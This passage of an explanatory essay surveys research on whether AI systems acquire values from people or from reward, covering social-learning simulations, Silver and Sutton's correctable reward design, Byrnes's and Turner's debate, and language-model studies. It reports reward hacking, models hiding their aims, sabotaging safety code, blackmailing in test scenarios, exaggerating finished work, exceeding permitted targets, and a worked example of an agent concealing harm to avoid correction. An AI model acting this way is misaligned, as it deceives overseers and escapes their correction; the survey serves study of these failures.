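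The agents also copied experts that took an incorrect route, and they repeated that route after the expert had gone, even though this lowered their reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues identify this as goal misgeneralisation. In training the experts were almost always right, so copying the expert and visiting the spheres in the correct order earned the same reward, much as going right and getting the coin did in CoinRun. They suggest also training with unreliable experts, so that agents learn which experts to copy.

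### Inferring a group's values from its behaviour

An agent could also work out what people value by watching them, without any reward from them. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, tried this in a version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks make onion soup in separate kitchens, and one has to walk much farther to get onions. The other can help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making its own soups.

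Of the 300 people recruited in the United States, 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, with the easier kitchen, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for every soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. Individuals within each group differed by more than the gap between these averages. Ethnicity, gender, age and political views together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

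The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning separately for each group. This method searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good way to maximise reward. The function they inferred from Latino participants gave more reward for an onion on the bridge, and an agent trained on it placed a higher value on sharing, including in six new kitchens where helping took more or less effort than before.

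A reward function of this kind lasts as long as nobody changes it, because the agent no longer depends on the people who inspired it. But it may not capture their values. The participants never played in the new kitchens, so nobody knows whether they would have shared as the agents did. De Font-Reaulx's warning also applies, since someone might share an onion out of kindness or in the hope of getting help later. Participants who received onions from a computer-controlled cook in the second round shared more in the third, while those who received none didn't change. A fixed reward for leaving onions on the bridge wouldn't account for this response unless the agent also kept track of who had helped it.

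In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what happens to others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It therefore doesn't have to infer their rewards. This estimate then affects the agent's own reward or how it learns. It is an accurate guide to others' rewards if the agents want the same things, but in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry field, an agent that likes red berries would overestimate how much a neighbour that prefers green ones enjoys red ones.

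Social learners may also pass on knowledge about the world that stays useful when rewards change. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) changed the rewards after simulated learners had finished training. All but one type of social learner ended up with more accurate estimates of future reward than learners that had trained alone. This is evidence about adapting to a new reward, which is nearly the opposite of keeping an old value.

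### Joining an unfamiliar community

Language models have read about many human norms, so they may seem to follow a community's rules when they are only recalling them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. A newcomer joins five to nine simulated agents in a place such as a café or a shop. It has 200 steps to work out the hidden norm from what the others do and which actions get a red cross. It must then complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

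Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven language models tested, completing 55.3% of the tasks without a violation. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working the norm out. The human score of 88% uses the best performance on each norm, from about four people, so a typical person might do worse.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and hardly at all from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed 173 unpunished moves that broke this supposed rule, but dropped the idea only when it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

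Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps on each norm, but these succeeded on only 8% to 12.7% of the tasks. One of the two designs completed every task when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but only about 11% when there were. It seems to have learned that doing anything was risky, rather than learning the norm.

NormGym measures whether an agent can discover a norm and follow it soon afterwards, but not whether the agent would keep following it if breaking it became advantageous.

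### Care that reward cannot outbid

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) mainly examines whether socially learned values last in simulated agents. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people more than about itself. Balogh argues that a machine would first have to learn to care, as a child does. In his simulation, a "mother" network raises a "child" network in a small world where people sometimes ask for water. The child can bring it or continue its own task, which earns reward. Anyone who asks must get water within two steps, and the water is sometimes poisoned.

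Balogh proves that if neither a learner's reward nor its observations depend on what happens to others, it will develop in exactly the same way whatever harm it does to them. The result is close to obvious, but it formalizes the point that kindness alone can't teach good values to an agent that wants only paperclips.

The child therefore has a separate measure of how acceptable each action is to the people it affects. The scale runs from 0 for poisoning someone to 1 for doing no harm, with 0.2 for leaving someone thirsty. The measure also counts later consequences. For example, the water may be poisoned with two steps remaining. If the child spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody yet but no longer has time to replace the water with clean water, so that action scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1. The mother teaches the child this measure and then leaves.

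The measure acts as a veto. If any available action scores at least 0.5, the child may choose only among such actions, and it does so according to its own reward. Balogh shows why multiplying the child's reward by the score wouldn't be enough. Suppose bringing water earns 3 in thanks, while the child's own task is worth 20 but scores only 0.2. After multiplication the task is still worth 4, so the child would leave the person thirsty. The veto rules out that choice however large the task's reward is.

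After the mother was gone, the child kept learning and its own reward grew. In tests of the design, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. In a second world, where the child had to choose what to say to people, the networks said nothing harmful in 270 episodes.

The learned care is more secure here than the learned value in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's study, where a large enough reward for something else could have drawn the learner away from the green square. The design also departs further from the idea of a single reward, because the veto isn't part of the number the child maximises. But the care lasts because the child can't change what it has learned about it. The definition of harm is fixed from the start, the child's own reward can't alter the measure, and the guarantee requires a correct model of what each action leads to. The measure also relies on 27 ready-made descriptions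 of a person's situation, which would be far harder to supply outside such a small world. Hinton thinks a caring system able to switch off its care wouldn't want to, but Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto.

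## What aims does reward training give an AI?

Balogh's simulated child kept caring for people because he gave it no way to change that. Silver and Sutton take nearly the opposite approach for AI that learns from experience. They want its reward function to keep changing, so that its users can correct it.

The 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" accepts that a single fixed reward doesn't look like a good way to build a general assistant, even if it could produce intelligence. An agent that maximised a company's profits, for example, would keep doing so whatever its users wanted. The essay therefore sketches how the reward could follow the user's goal.

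### A reward function that users can correct

Many things in the world can be measured, such as heart rates, exam results, sales and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose among these measurements and combine them into one number, the agent's reward. The network would also take in the agent's conversations with its user. If she asked for help with her fitness, the reward might depend on her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. If she wanted to learn Spanish, it might be her exam results.

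The user could also say how satisfied she was, and her feedback would adjust the network. Learning would then happen at two levels:

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_w(x_t)\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[F]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent and its instruments record at step $t$, $r_w$ is the reward network with settings $w$, and $F$ is the user's feedback. At the lower level, the agent finds the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under the current settings. At the upper level, the system looks for the settings whose policy pleases the user most.

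Suppose the network first gives 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep. On an ordinary day the user walks 10,000 steps and sleeps for 8 hours, which earns 18 points. The assistant finds that it can earn 19 by waking her before dawn for a long walk, so that she takes 14,000 steps and sleeps for 5 hours. After a week she says she is exhausted, and the upper level raises the reward for an hour of sleep to 2 points. A day with the early walk now earns 24 points and an ordinary day earns 26, so the assistant lets her sleep.

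This takes little human effort, since a watch can record steps and sleep all day while the user comments perhaps once a week. The design resembles the two searches Singh and colleagues described, with the user's satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness. It also keeps the idea of a single reward. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say one can regard the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that helps the agent earn it.

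### Taking the reward literally

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience. But he thinks this plan would produce an AI that cooperates with people only while doing so benefits it, and doesn't care whether they live or die.

A computer calculates the reward its code specifies, even if the programmer intended something else. If the code counts steps on a wearable tracker, the AI could take the tracker from its user and attach it to a paint-shaking machine. If the code counts hours of unconsciousness as sleep, the AI could drug her. Even with perfect measurements, a sufficiently powerful AI could get more reward by threatening to kill her unless she exercised and preventing her from turning it off. Given five years to teach someone Spanish, it could make copies of itself to earn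 or steal money, in case the money was useful for hiring tutors or bribing the examiner.

No fitness app could do most of this, but Byrnes argues that the reward gives a more capable system no reason to refrain. Weak systems already find similar shortcuts when they can. In one case he cites, a student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The program won by default after requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed.

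People also tend to reward the wrong things for understandable reasons. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Suppose an AI tutor gets 1 point for each completed lesson and 10 when its student can hold a conversation in Spanish, after which the lessons stop. If it teaches well, the student needs 30 lessons and the tutor earns 40 points. If it gives her an easy lesson every day for a year and she never learns to converse, it earns 365 points. The reward treats lessons as an end, though they were only a means to conversation. Steps and hours of sleep are likewise means to being fit.

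In the two-level design, the student would eventually complain and the reward would change. Silver made this argument on a DeepMind podcast, using the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. If the system's overall goal was human well-being, he said, it would notice people's distress and start pursuing something else. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

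Byrnes replies that feedback is one more measurement. An AI that is rewarded for signs of happiness can get more reward by forcing people to show those signs, or by altering people to show them more often. He also doubts that the upper level helps, and compares its options to a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the network can combine 100 measurements in any proportion, but every combination would be disastrous for a powerful AI to maximise, then a clever way of choosing between them still leads to disaster.

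That argument works only if every combination is disastrous, and Byrnes gives examples of this but no proof. Silver and Sutton's network also takes in what the user says, so it could perhaps learn something closer to what she means than any formula about steps. Byrnes answers that trained networks are easy to exploit. A network that scores behaviour is reliable for cases like the ones it learned from, but an agent looking for the highest score will end up in cases unlike those. For example, when programmers search for the picture that most strongly triggers an image classifier's label for some object, they usually get a bizarre pattern instead of a photograph.

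Suppose a scoring network is nearly right about ordinary plans but badly overrates one strange plan in a million. Someone who uses it to choose among ten plans will probably never notice the error. An agent that considers ten million plans will come across about ten of the overrated ones and pick one of them. A designer could penalise unfamiliar plans, but Byrnes points out that this would also rule out the new ideas that people want such an agent to produce.

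### When the agent sees the correction coming

Engineers have dealt with reward hacking for years by watching what an agent does, turning it off, changing something and trying again. The designers of an agent for the racing game CoastRunners wanted it to finish the course, but it scored points by driving its burning boat in circles. They could have responded by putting rewards along the course or removing the targets it was circling. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems.

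He thinks it will fail when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to turn it off can hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer. It can do this without malice, using the same planning skill that makes it useful.

The two-level design doesn't obviously avoid this. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each paperclip and can make 100 a month. If people see the harm it does, they will change its reward function after a month and it will make no more. If it spends a tenth of its effort on concealment, it can make 90 a month for as long as the deception lasts. Under its present reward function, deception gives a higher total reward by the end of the second month. A designer could instead have the AI plan for whatever reward it will receive after any changes. It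 would then have no reason to protect its paperclip goal, but it would have a reason to steer its user towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience increases some risks. An agent that works alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't reason in human terms may be harder to understand. But they also see safety benefits. The agent could recognise that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. Its users could gradually correct a bad reward function, much as people revise the goals they set one another when they see someone exploiting them. For example, they could correct an agent rewarded for making paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow down an AI's efforts to improve itself. They say that none of this guarantees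 perfect alignment.

The comparison with people works best while the agent is weak. A manager can rewrite a bonus scheme because her sales staff can't stop her, and most of them have scruples anyway. Slow experiments limit drug development, but they slow an AI much less when it is writing software or persuading people.

Recognising someone's distress is also different from minding it. In Byrnes's example, an observer who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but this doesn't make the observer want Ahmed to have ice cream. Byrnes thinks people overlook the difference because inborn social drives make most of them care at least a little about others.

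A designer could also limit how far ahead the agent looks, for example by rewarding fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have little reason to plan a takeover, but it would be useless for the goals lasting months or years that Silver and Sutton have in mind. Researchers at DeepMind have worked on a milder version called MONA, which replaces reward for later results with an overseer's approval of each step. Byrnes notes that the MONA researchers want to prevent effective strategies that people don't understand, while Silver and Sutton hope for them. Byrnes reluctantly suspects that general intelligence needs long-term goals.

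Byrnes expects that a suitable reward function and training environment exist, because humans are capable and sometimes kind, and he thinks their brains learn by a kind of reinforcement learning. He makes a stronger case that nobody has yet described such a reward function than that an AI trained without one would almost certainly be ruthless.

### Does an agent end up wanting its reward?

Much of the argument so far concerns what would happen if an AI maximised its reward function. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects to the step from "training selects for high reward" to "the trained agent wants high reward". He is mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly. A basic version of the update is

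$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings of the agent's network, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $A$ measures how much better than usual things went after action $a$ in situation $s$. The last term is the direction of change that makes the same action more likely next time.

Suppose his rubbish-collecting robot can either bin a piece of rubbish or leave it, and a single setting, $\theta$, controls the choice. The probability of binning is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot bins the rubbish and the trainer presses the reward button. If $A$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62%. The reward affected how much the robot's tendency to bin rubbish grew, but the robot never had to see the reward or think about it.

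Now suppose the robot learns that the button produces these updates. Turner questions the common expectation that a clever robot would seize the button, since its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about updates. A robot that cares about tidiness even has a reason to leave the button alone, because each update would make it more likely to press again, and eventually it would keep pressing while rubbish piled up. Turner thinks many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

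Some textbook algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner observes that if this applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. But these proofs typically require the agent to try every action repeatedly, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

He also thinks the argument from selection would support other conclusions equally well. If only red objects gave reward in training, then selecting for reward also selected for reaching red objects, and the argument doesn't show which of the two the agent cares about. The same argument would wrongly imply that people care mainly about genetic fitness.

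Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking their training will strengthen. This weakens the snake-pit argument, because a reward function that would be terrible as a final goal might still be useful in training. For example, a teacher who gives out gold stars for reading would be dismayed by a pupil who cared only about the stars, but some pupils who get them come to like books.

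### Why Byrnes is not reassured

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to agents that learn a policy directly, without a model of the world. Byrnes considers agents that plan with such a model and judge the plans with a value function. Training pushes the value function to predict reward, so it scores plans higher when they contain whatever has usually come just before reward.

He agrees with Turner that such an agent need not want the reward signal itself. If reward follows a button press, he expects the agent to want the button pressed. It might not want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind the button unless it had done so before and been rewarded. Similarly, a person will refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, if their value function rates the prospect as bad. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant,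 in effect rewriting their own reward function to match what they care about.

Most of us admire someone who does this, but it should worry a designer who relies on a reward function to control an AI. The AI might also rewrite that function to protect an aim nobody intended. It would need to succeed only once, because a later correction would come too late.

Byrnes also argues that an AI could be indifferent to people, and therefore dangerous, whether it wants reward, button presses or tidy floors. He doubts that kindness would appear early in training and then grow stronger by earning reward. If an AI gets reward whenever its supervisor smiles, "make the supervisor smile" is an easier idea to learn than "be kind". The smile also comes immediately before the reward and matches it more closely than kindness does.

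Turner and Byrnes therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Turner gives a good reason not to assume that trained agents want reward, but that isn't a reason to expect them to be kind. They disagree mainly about how hard it would be to train the right aims. Byrnes thinks this would take a kind of reward function that nobody has invented, while Turner thinks ordinary rewards might be enough if they strengthen the right thoughts.

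Turner and Byrnes both make an exception for language models. Turner has since said he considers a reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already read about reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that this can happen. Byrnes thinks the friendly manner of today's language models is some evidence that they are friendly, since they mostly imitate human text.

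### When cheating spreads

In older systems, agents mostly found reward hacks by accident while exploring. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent language models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then deliberately do something they shouldn't to score well.

Such cheating doesn't prove that the model's training rewarded cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes gaming a task from exploiting a badly specified reward during training. Either can happen without the other. For example, training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it game tasks. Some people speculate that a model could learn persistence from well-specified rewards and then become so persistent that it cheats when it can't succeed honestly.

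Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what else a model learns when its training rewards cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a language model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. One way was to make a program exit early with a code that the grader would count as success. They then gave the model reward training on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

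Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it reward. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to hide its real aims in about half of its answers. When they gave it code from safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage it about 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who described harmful plans.

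Safety training based on human preferences only partly helped. After ordinary safety training, which consisted of conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied.

Another remedy was to tell the model during reward training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model normally associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthens both. They think permission weakens this association because the cheating no longer counts as bad.

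This result strongly supports Turner's view that a reward doesn't determine an agent's aims. The two versions of the model were rewarded for the same tricks on the same tasks, but a line of instructions made them turn out very differently. The result also supports Byrnes's worry about training that rewards bad conduct. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and told the model how to cheat.

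### Fixing the failures that are easy to see

Developers have made some kinds of misconduct much rarer from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, designed after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The comparison doesn't show how much of this drop in dangerous persistence came from reward training.

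This improvement is relevant to an exchange in the comments below Byrnes's essay. A reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable AI, which would give them some of the tools for alignment. Byrnes replied that the dishonesty of models like o3 was probably a minor fault in their training, and that companies would soon correct it without any new ideas. He expected such fixes to fail only later, with AI that learned mainly from reward.

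About a year later, in April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that models still exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This evidence comes from one researcher's experience with the models rather than an experiment. It fits a pattern in which companies fix the failures they can detect, but models' work still looks better than it is where checking is difficult. GPT-6 Astra's improvement also fits this pattern, since exceeding a permitted target is easy to detect.

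### Learners that have never read human text

The Anthropic experiment's result depended on the model having learned from human writing that people who cheat also tend to lie, and that cheating with permission is different. An agent trained only on reward wouldn't make these associations. Cheating at one task probably wouldn't lead it to sabotage safety research, and telling it that cheating was acceptable wouldn't help. But it also wouldn't have learned any human decency that cheating could weaken.

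OpenAI's test of permitted targets likewise covered only language models. The evidence about pure reward learners comes from simple systems, such as the CoinRun agents and the burning boat. These systems show that such learners exploit flaws in a reward and pick up unintended aims, but none understood enough about people to deceive or care about anyone. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that failures like these will become a serious problem again if a new kind of AI replaces language models, because programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language.

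Silver now proposes to look for such problems in simulations. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he says his company will be able to see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Nobody has this evidence yet. The simulations would be most informative if researchers sometimes let the agent get more reward by harming a weaker one that could neither retaliate nor report it, and let the agent keep learning afterwards. An agent that was kind only because kindness had been rewarded would then have a reason to stop being kind.

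Even so, an agent as clever as the ones Byrnes worries about might realise that it was in a simulation and behave well until it got out. Byrnes also expects developers who see warning signs to adjust the reward until the signs disappear, and then to conclude that they have solved the problem. To guard against this, researchers could reserve some of the simulated situations for testing.

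## Can an AI take its values from human culture?

The CoinRun agents were trained without any text, whereas a language model is first trained on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Language models are therefore the nearest existing test of whether an AI can learn its values from people. The test is imperfect because developers also choose examples, write principles and set rewards. A model may also be able to describe human values accurately without having those values itself.

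### How a language model learns from people

A language model is first trained to predict text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token the writer used. To predict love letters and ransom notes well, the model has to capture how the people who write them think and talk. By the end of this stage it can continue either one, but nothing in the training has made it favor the values in the love letter over those in the ransom note.

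Developers then give the model a more definite character. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training method that OpenAI made standard in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. People wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. People also compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

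A reward model gives each answer a score, $r$. Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

so an answer that scores 1 point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Many developers now have an AI do much of the rating, guided by written principles.

### Raters and caregivers

This technique inspired Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated caregiver. Like their learner's internal copy of her approval, a reward model predicts what people would say about behaviour they never saw. It can also fail in a similar way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite research showing that reward models trained on comparisons often learn to reward features that merely accompany good behaviour. If careful answers tend to be long, for example, the model may reward length.

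But their learner kept its copy and went on learning from it after the caregiver left. A chatbot's reward model normally stays with the developer, and the chatbot's network stops changing before the public uses it. In this respect, the chatbot is more like the simulated learner whose learning the researchers switched off. Its good behaviour could be a habit that training with different rewards would soon replace.

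A caregiver also lives with the child. If a boy talks his way out of trouble, his mother may learn the truth the next day, and he still has to live with her. A rater sees one answer or a short conversation from the model and has no further contact with it, so advice that sounds good but turns out badly can still be preferred. A child who lies to his friends may also lose them, but a chatbot has no reputation or friendships to lose when it gets a bad rating.

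### Learning to flatter

Ratings of short conversations make flattery a natural thing to learn. Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before reward training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.41 higher. If the model started out giving both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up flattering people 98% of the time. A mild human weakness has become the model's nearly constant habit.

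OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Developers can reduce flattery once they measure it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found training methods that reduced ten common failures, including flattery, while preserving the model's abilities. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reward training on other tasks.

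### What models read about AI

A language model acting as an AI assistant can draw on everything in its training text about AIs, including a lot of science fiction about murderous ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior. They trained four small language models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced serious decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

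Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two options. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The models chose the bad option this often:

| What the model read | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
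|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered a harmful option and explained why it rejected that option, while the model trained on little text about AI had few examples of such choices. The improvement also extended to situations the documents didn't cover, so the model hadn't just memorised answers.

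All four models then received the same further training on conversations and on preferences between answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent that behaviour clearly.

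What a model reads therefore does affect it, but the effect isn't simply a matter of removing bad examples from the training text. These models were also far too weak to act as agents, so the questions measured their predictions of what an AI assistant would do. Tice and colleagues didn't give them the kind of reward training that leading companies now use.

Anthropic similarly argues for giving AI better role models than HAL 9000 and the Terminator. It sees its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, as a step towards providing one.

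### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has tested the effect of such a document. Earlier, in 2025, its researchers had put leading models in fictional dilemmas where bad conduct would help them reach their goals. In one, a model working with a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces Claude's behaviour mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of this training consisted of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from text. It treated the emails as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

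Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced its rate of bad conduct across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the explanations must have accounted for most of the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which Claude advises a person facing a dilemma, which are much less like the tests. These worked as well as the largest set of temptations, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely, bad conduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

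Documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of the documents was about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI calmly handling an ordinary difficult conversation and described its thinking.

Grusec and Goodnow claim that children need to understand and accept a standard, not just obey it. The results are good evidence that the model understood the principles, since it applied them to cases it hadn't studied. They are weaker evidence that it accepted them, because even after this training, the model gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believed and when they asked what it believed itself.

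Success on a familiar test can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which learned from the constitution and a wider range of examples.

Models can still misbehave in new situations. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents and found that its checks before release had shown no sign of such severe misconduct. Anthropic also says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

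### When the rewards change

The simulated caregiver's lessons mattered most once nobody was rewarding them. Kutasov and colleagues ran a gentler test on a small Claude model, with rewards that favoured the same conduct as the constitution. They gave four versions of the model reward training aimed at harmlessness, and the versions that had studied the constitution kept their advantage throughout. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

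Byrnes started a dispute that is mainly about how long learned values last under such pressure. He thinks today's language models are less ruthless than pure reward learners because they mostly imitate people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A model that learns to predict what a kind person would write next will write it. A child who sees someone being kind only learns what kindness looks like, and has to want to be kind before she copies it. If Byrnes is right, language models are an odd test of the social-learning view, because they pick up human conduct in a way that children can't.

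Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that reward training still adds little to what LLMs know. A model can learn something from every token of text, whereas a long attempt at a programming task may produce only a pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, while a page of text can easily carry hundreds. One estimate discussed below the essay is that reward training could take half of a model's computing power and supply only 0.01% of the information it learns.

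Lambert says that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for initial training. For a model called Beam, the initial training used 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, and the reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as much computing power.

A reader objected that the amount of information is the wrong measure. Most of what a model learns from text is facts unrelated to its aims, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. An aim may take little information to specify, so a small change could turn a friendly model into a ruthless one. Byrnes replied that text supplies aims as well. A model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat will act on that plan once it can use tools.

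The formula for the trained model's answers supports the reader's point. Suppose the model has read about some ruthless trick that it would use only once in 10,000 attempts before reward training, and the trick scores 1 point more than anything else it might do. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, ideal reward training would make it use the trick about 69% of the time. The reward would have made a rare behavior from human text common. Human writing contains enough cruelty and cunning that keeping a model to behavior found in it guarantees very little.

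Byrnes accepts that nobody knows how quickly reward training makes a model less nice, but he thinks that if a comparatively small amount already causes familiar reward-hacking problems, that is a bad sign for models that get more. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he describes a large group of people who worry about language models but are less pessimistic than he is. This group, which he associates with Anthropic's staff among others, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at perhaps 5% to 50% but doesn't expect ruthless AI by default.

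Experiments on whether reward training makes models seek reward have had mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found strong signs that OpenAI's o3 cared about its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their result with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reward training. The study was a course project on a single model, but it suggests that reward training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, because most of the debate so far has relied on qualitative arguments.

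### Lessons nobody meant to teach

Removing bad examples from a model's training data often works poorly as a way to keep it from learning bad values. Developers commonly train a new model on answers written by an older one, its teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that blackmailed people in the fictional test and also got confused about dates. For some small sets of training questions, removing the questions didn't stop these habits, but having a different teacher answer them did. The model had picked up the habits from teacher answers that didn't obviously display them.

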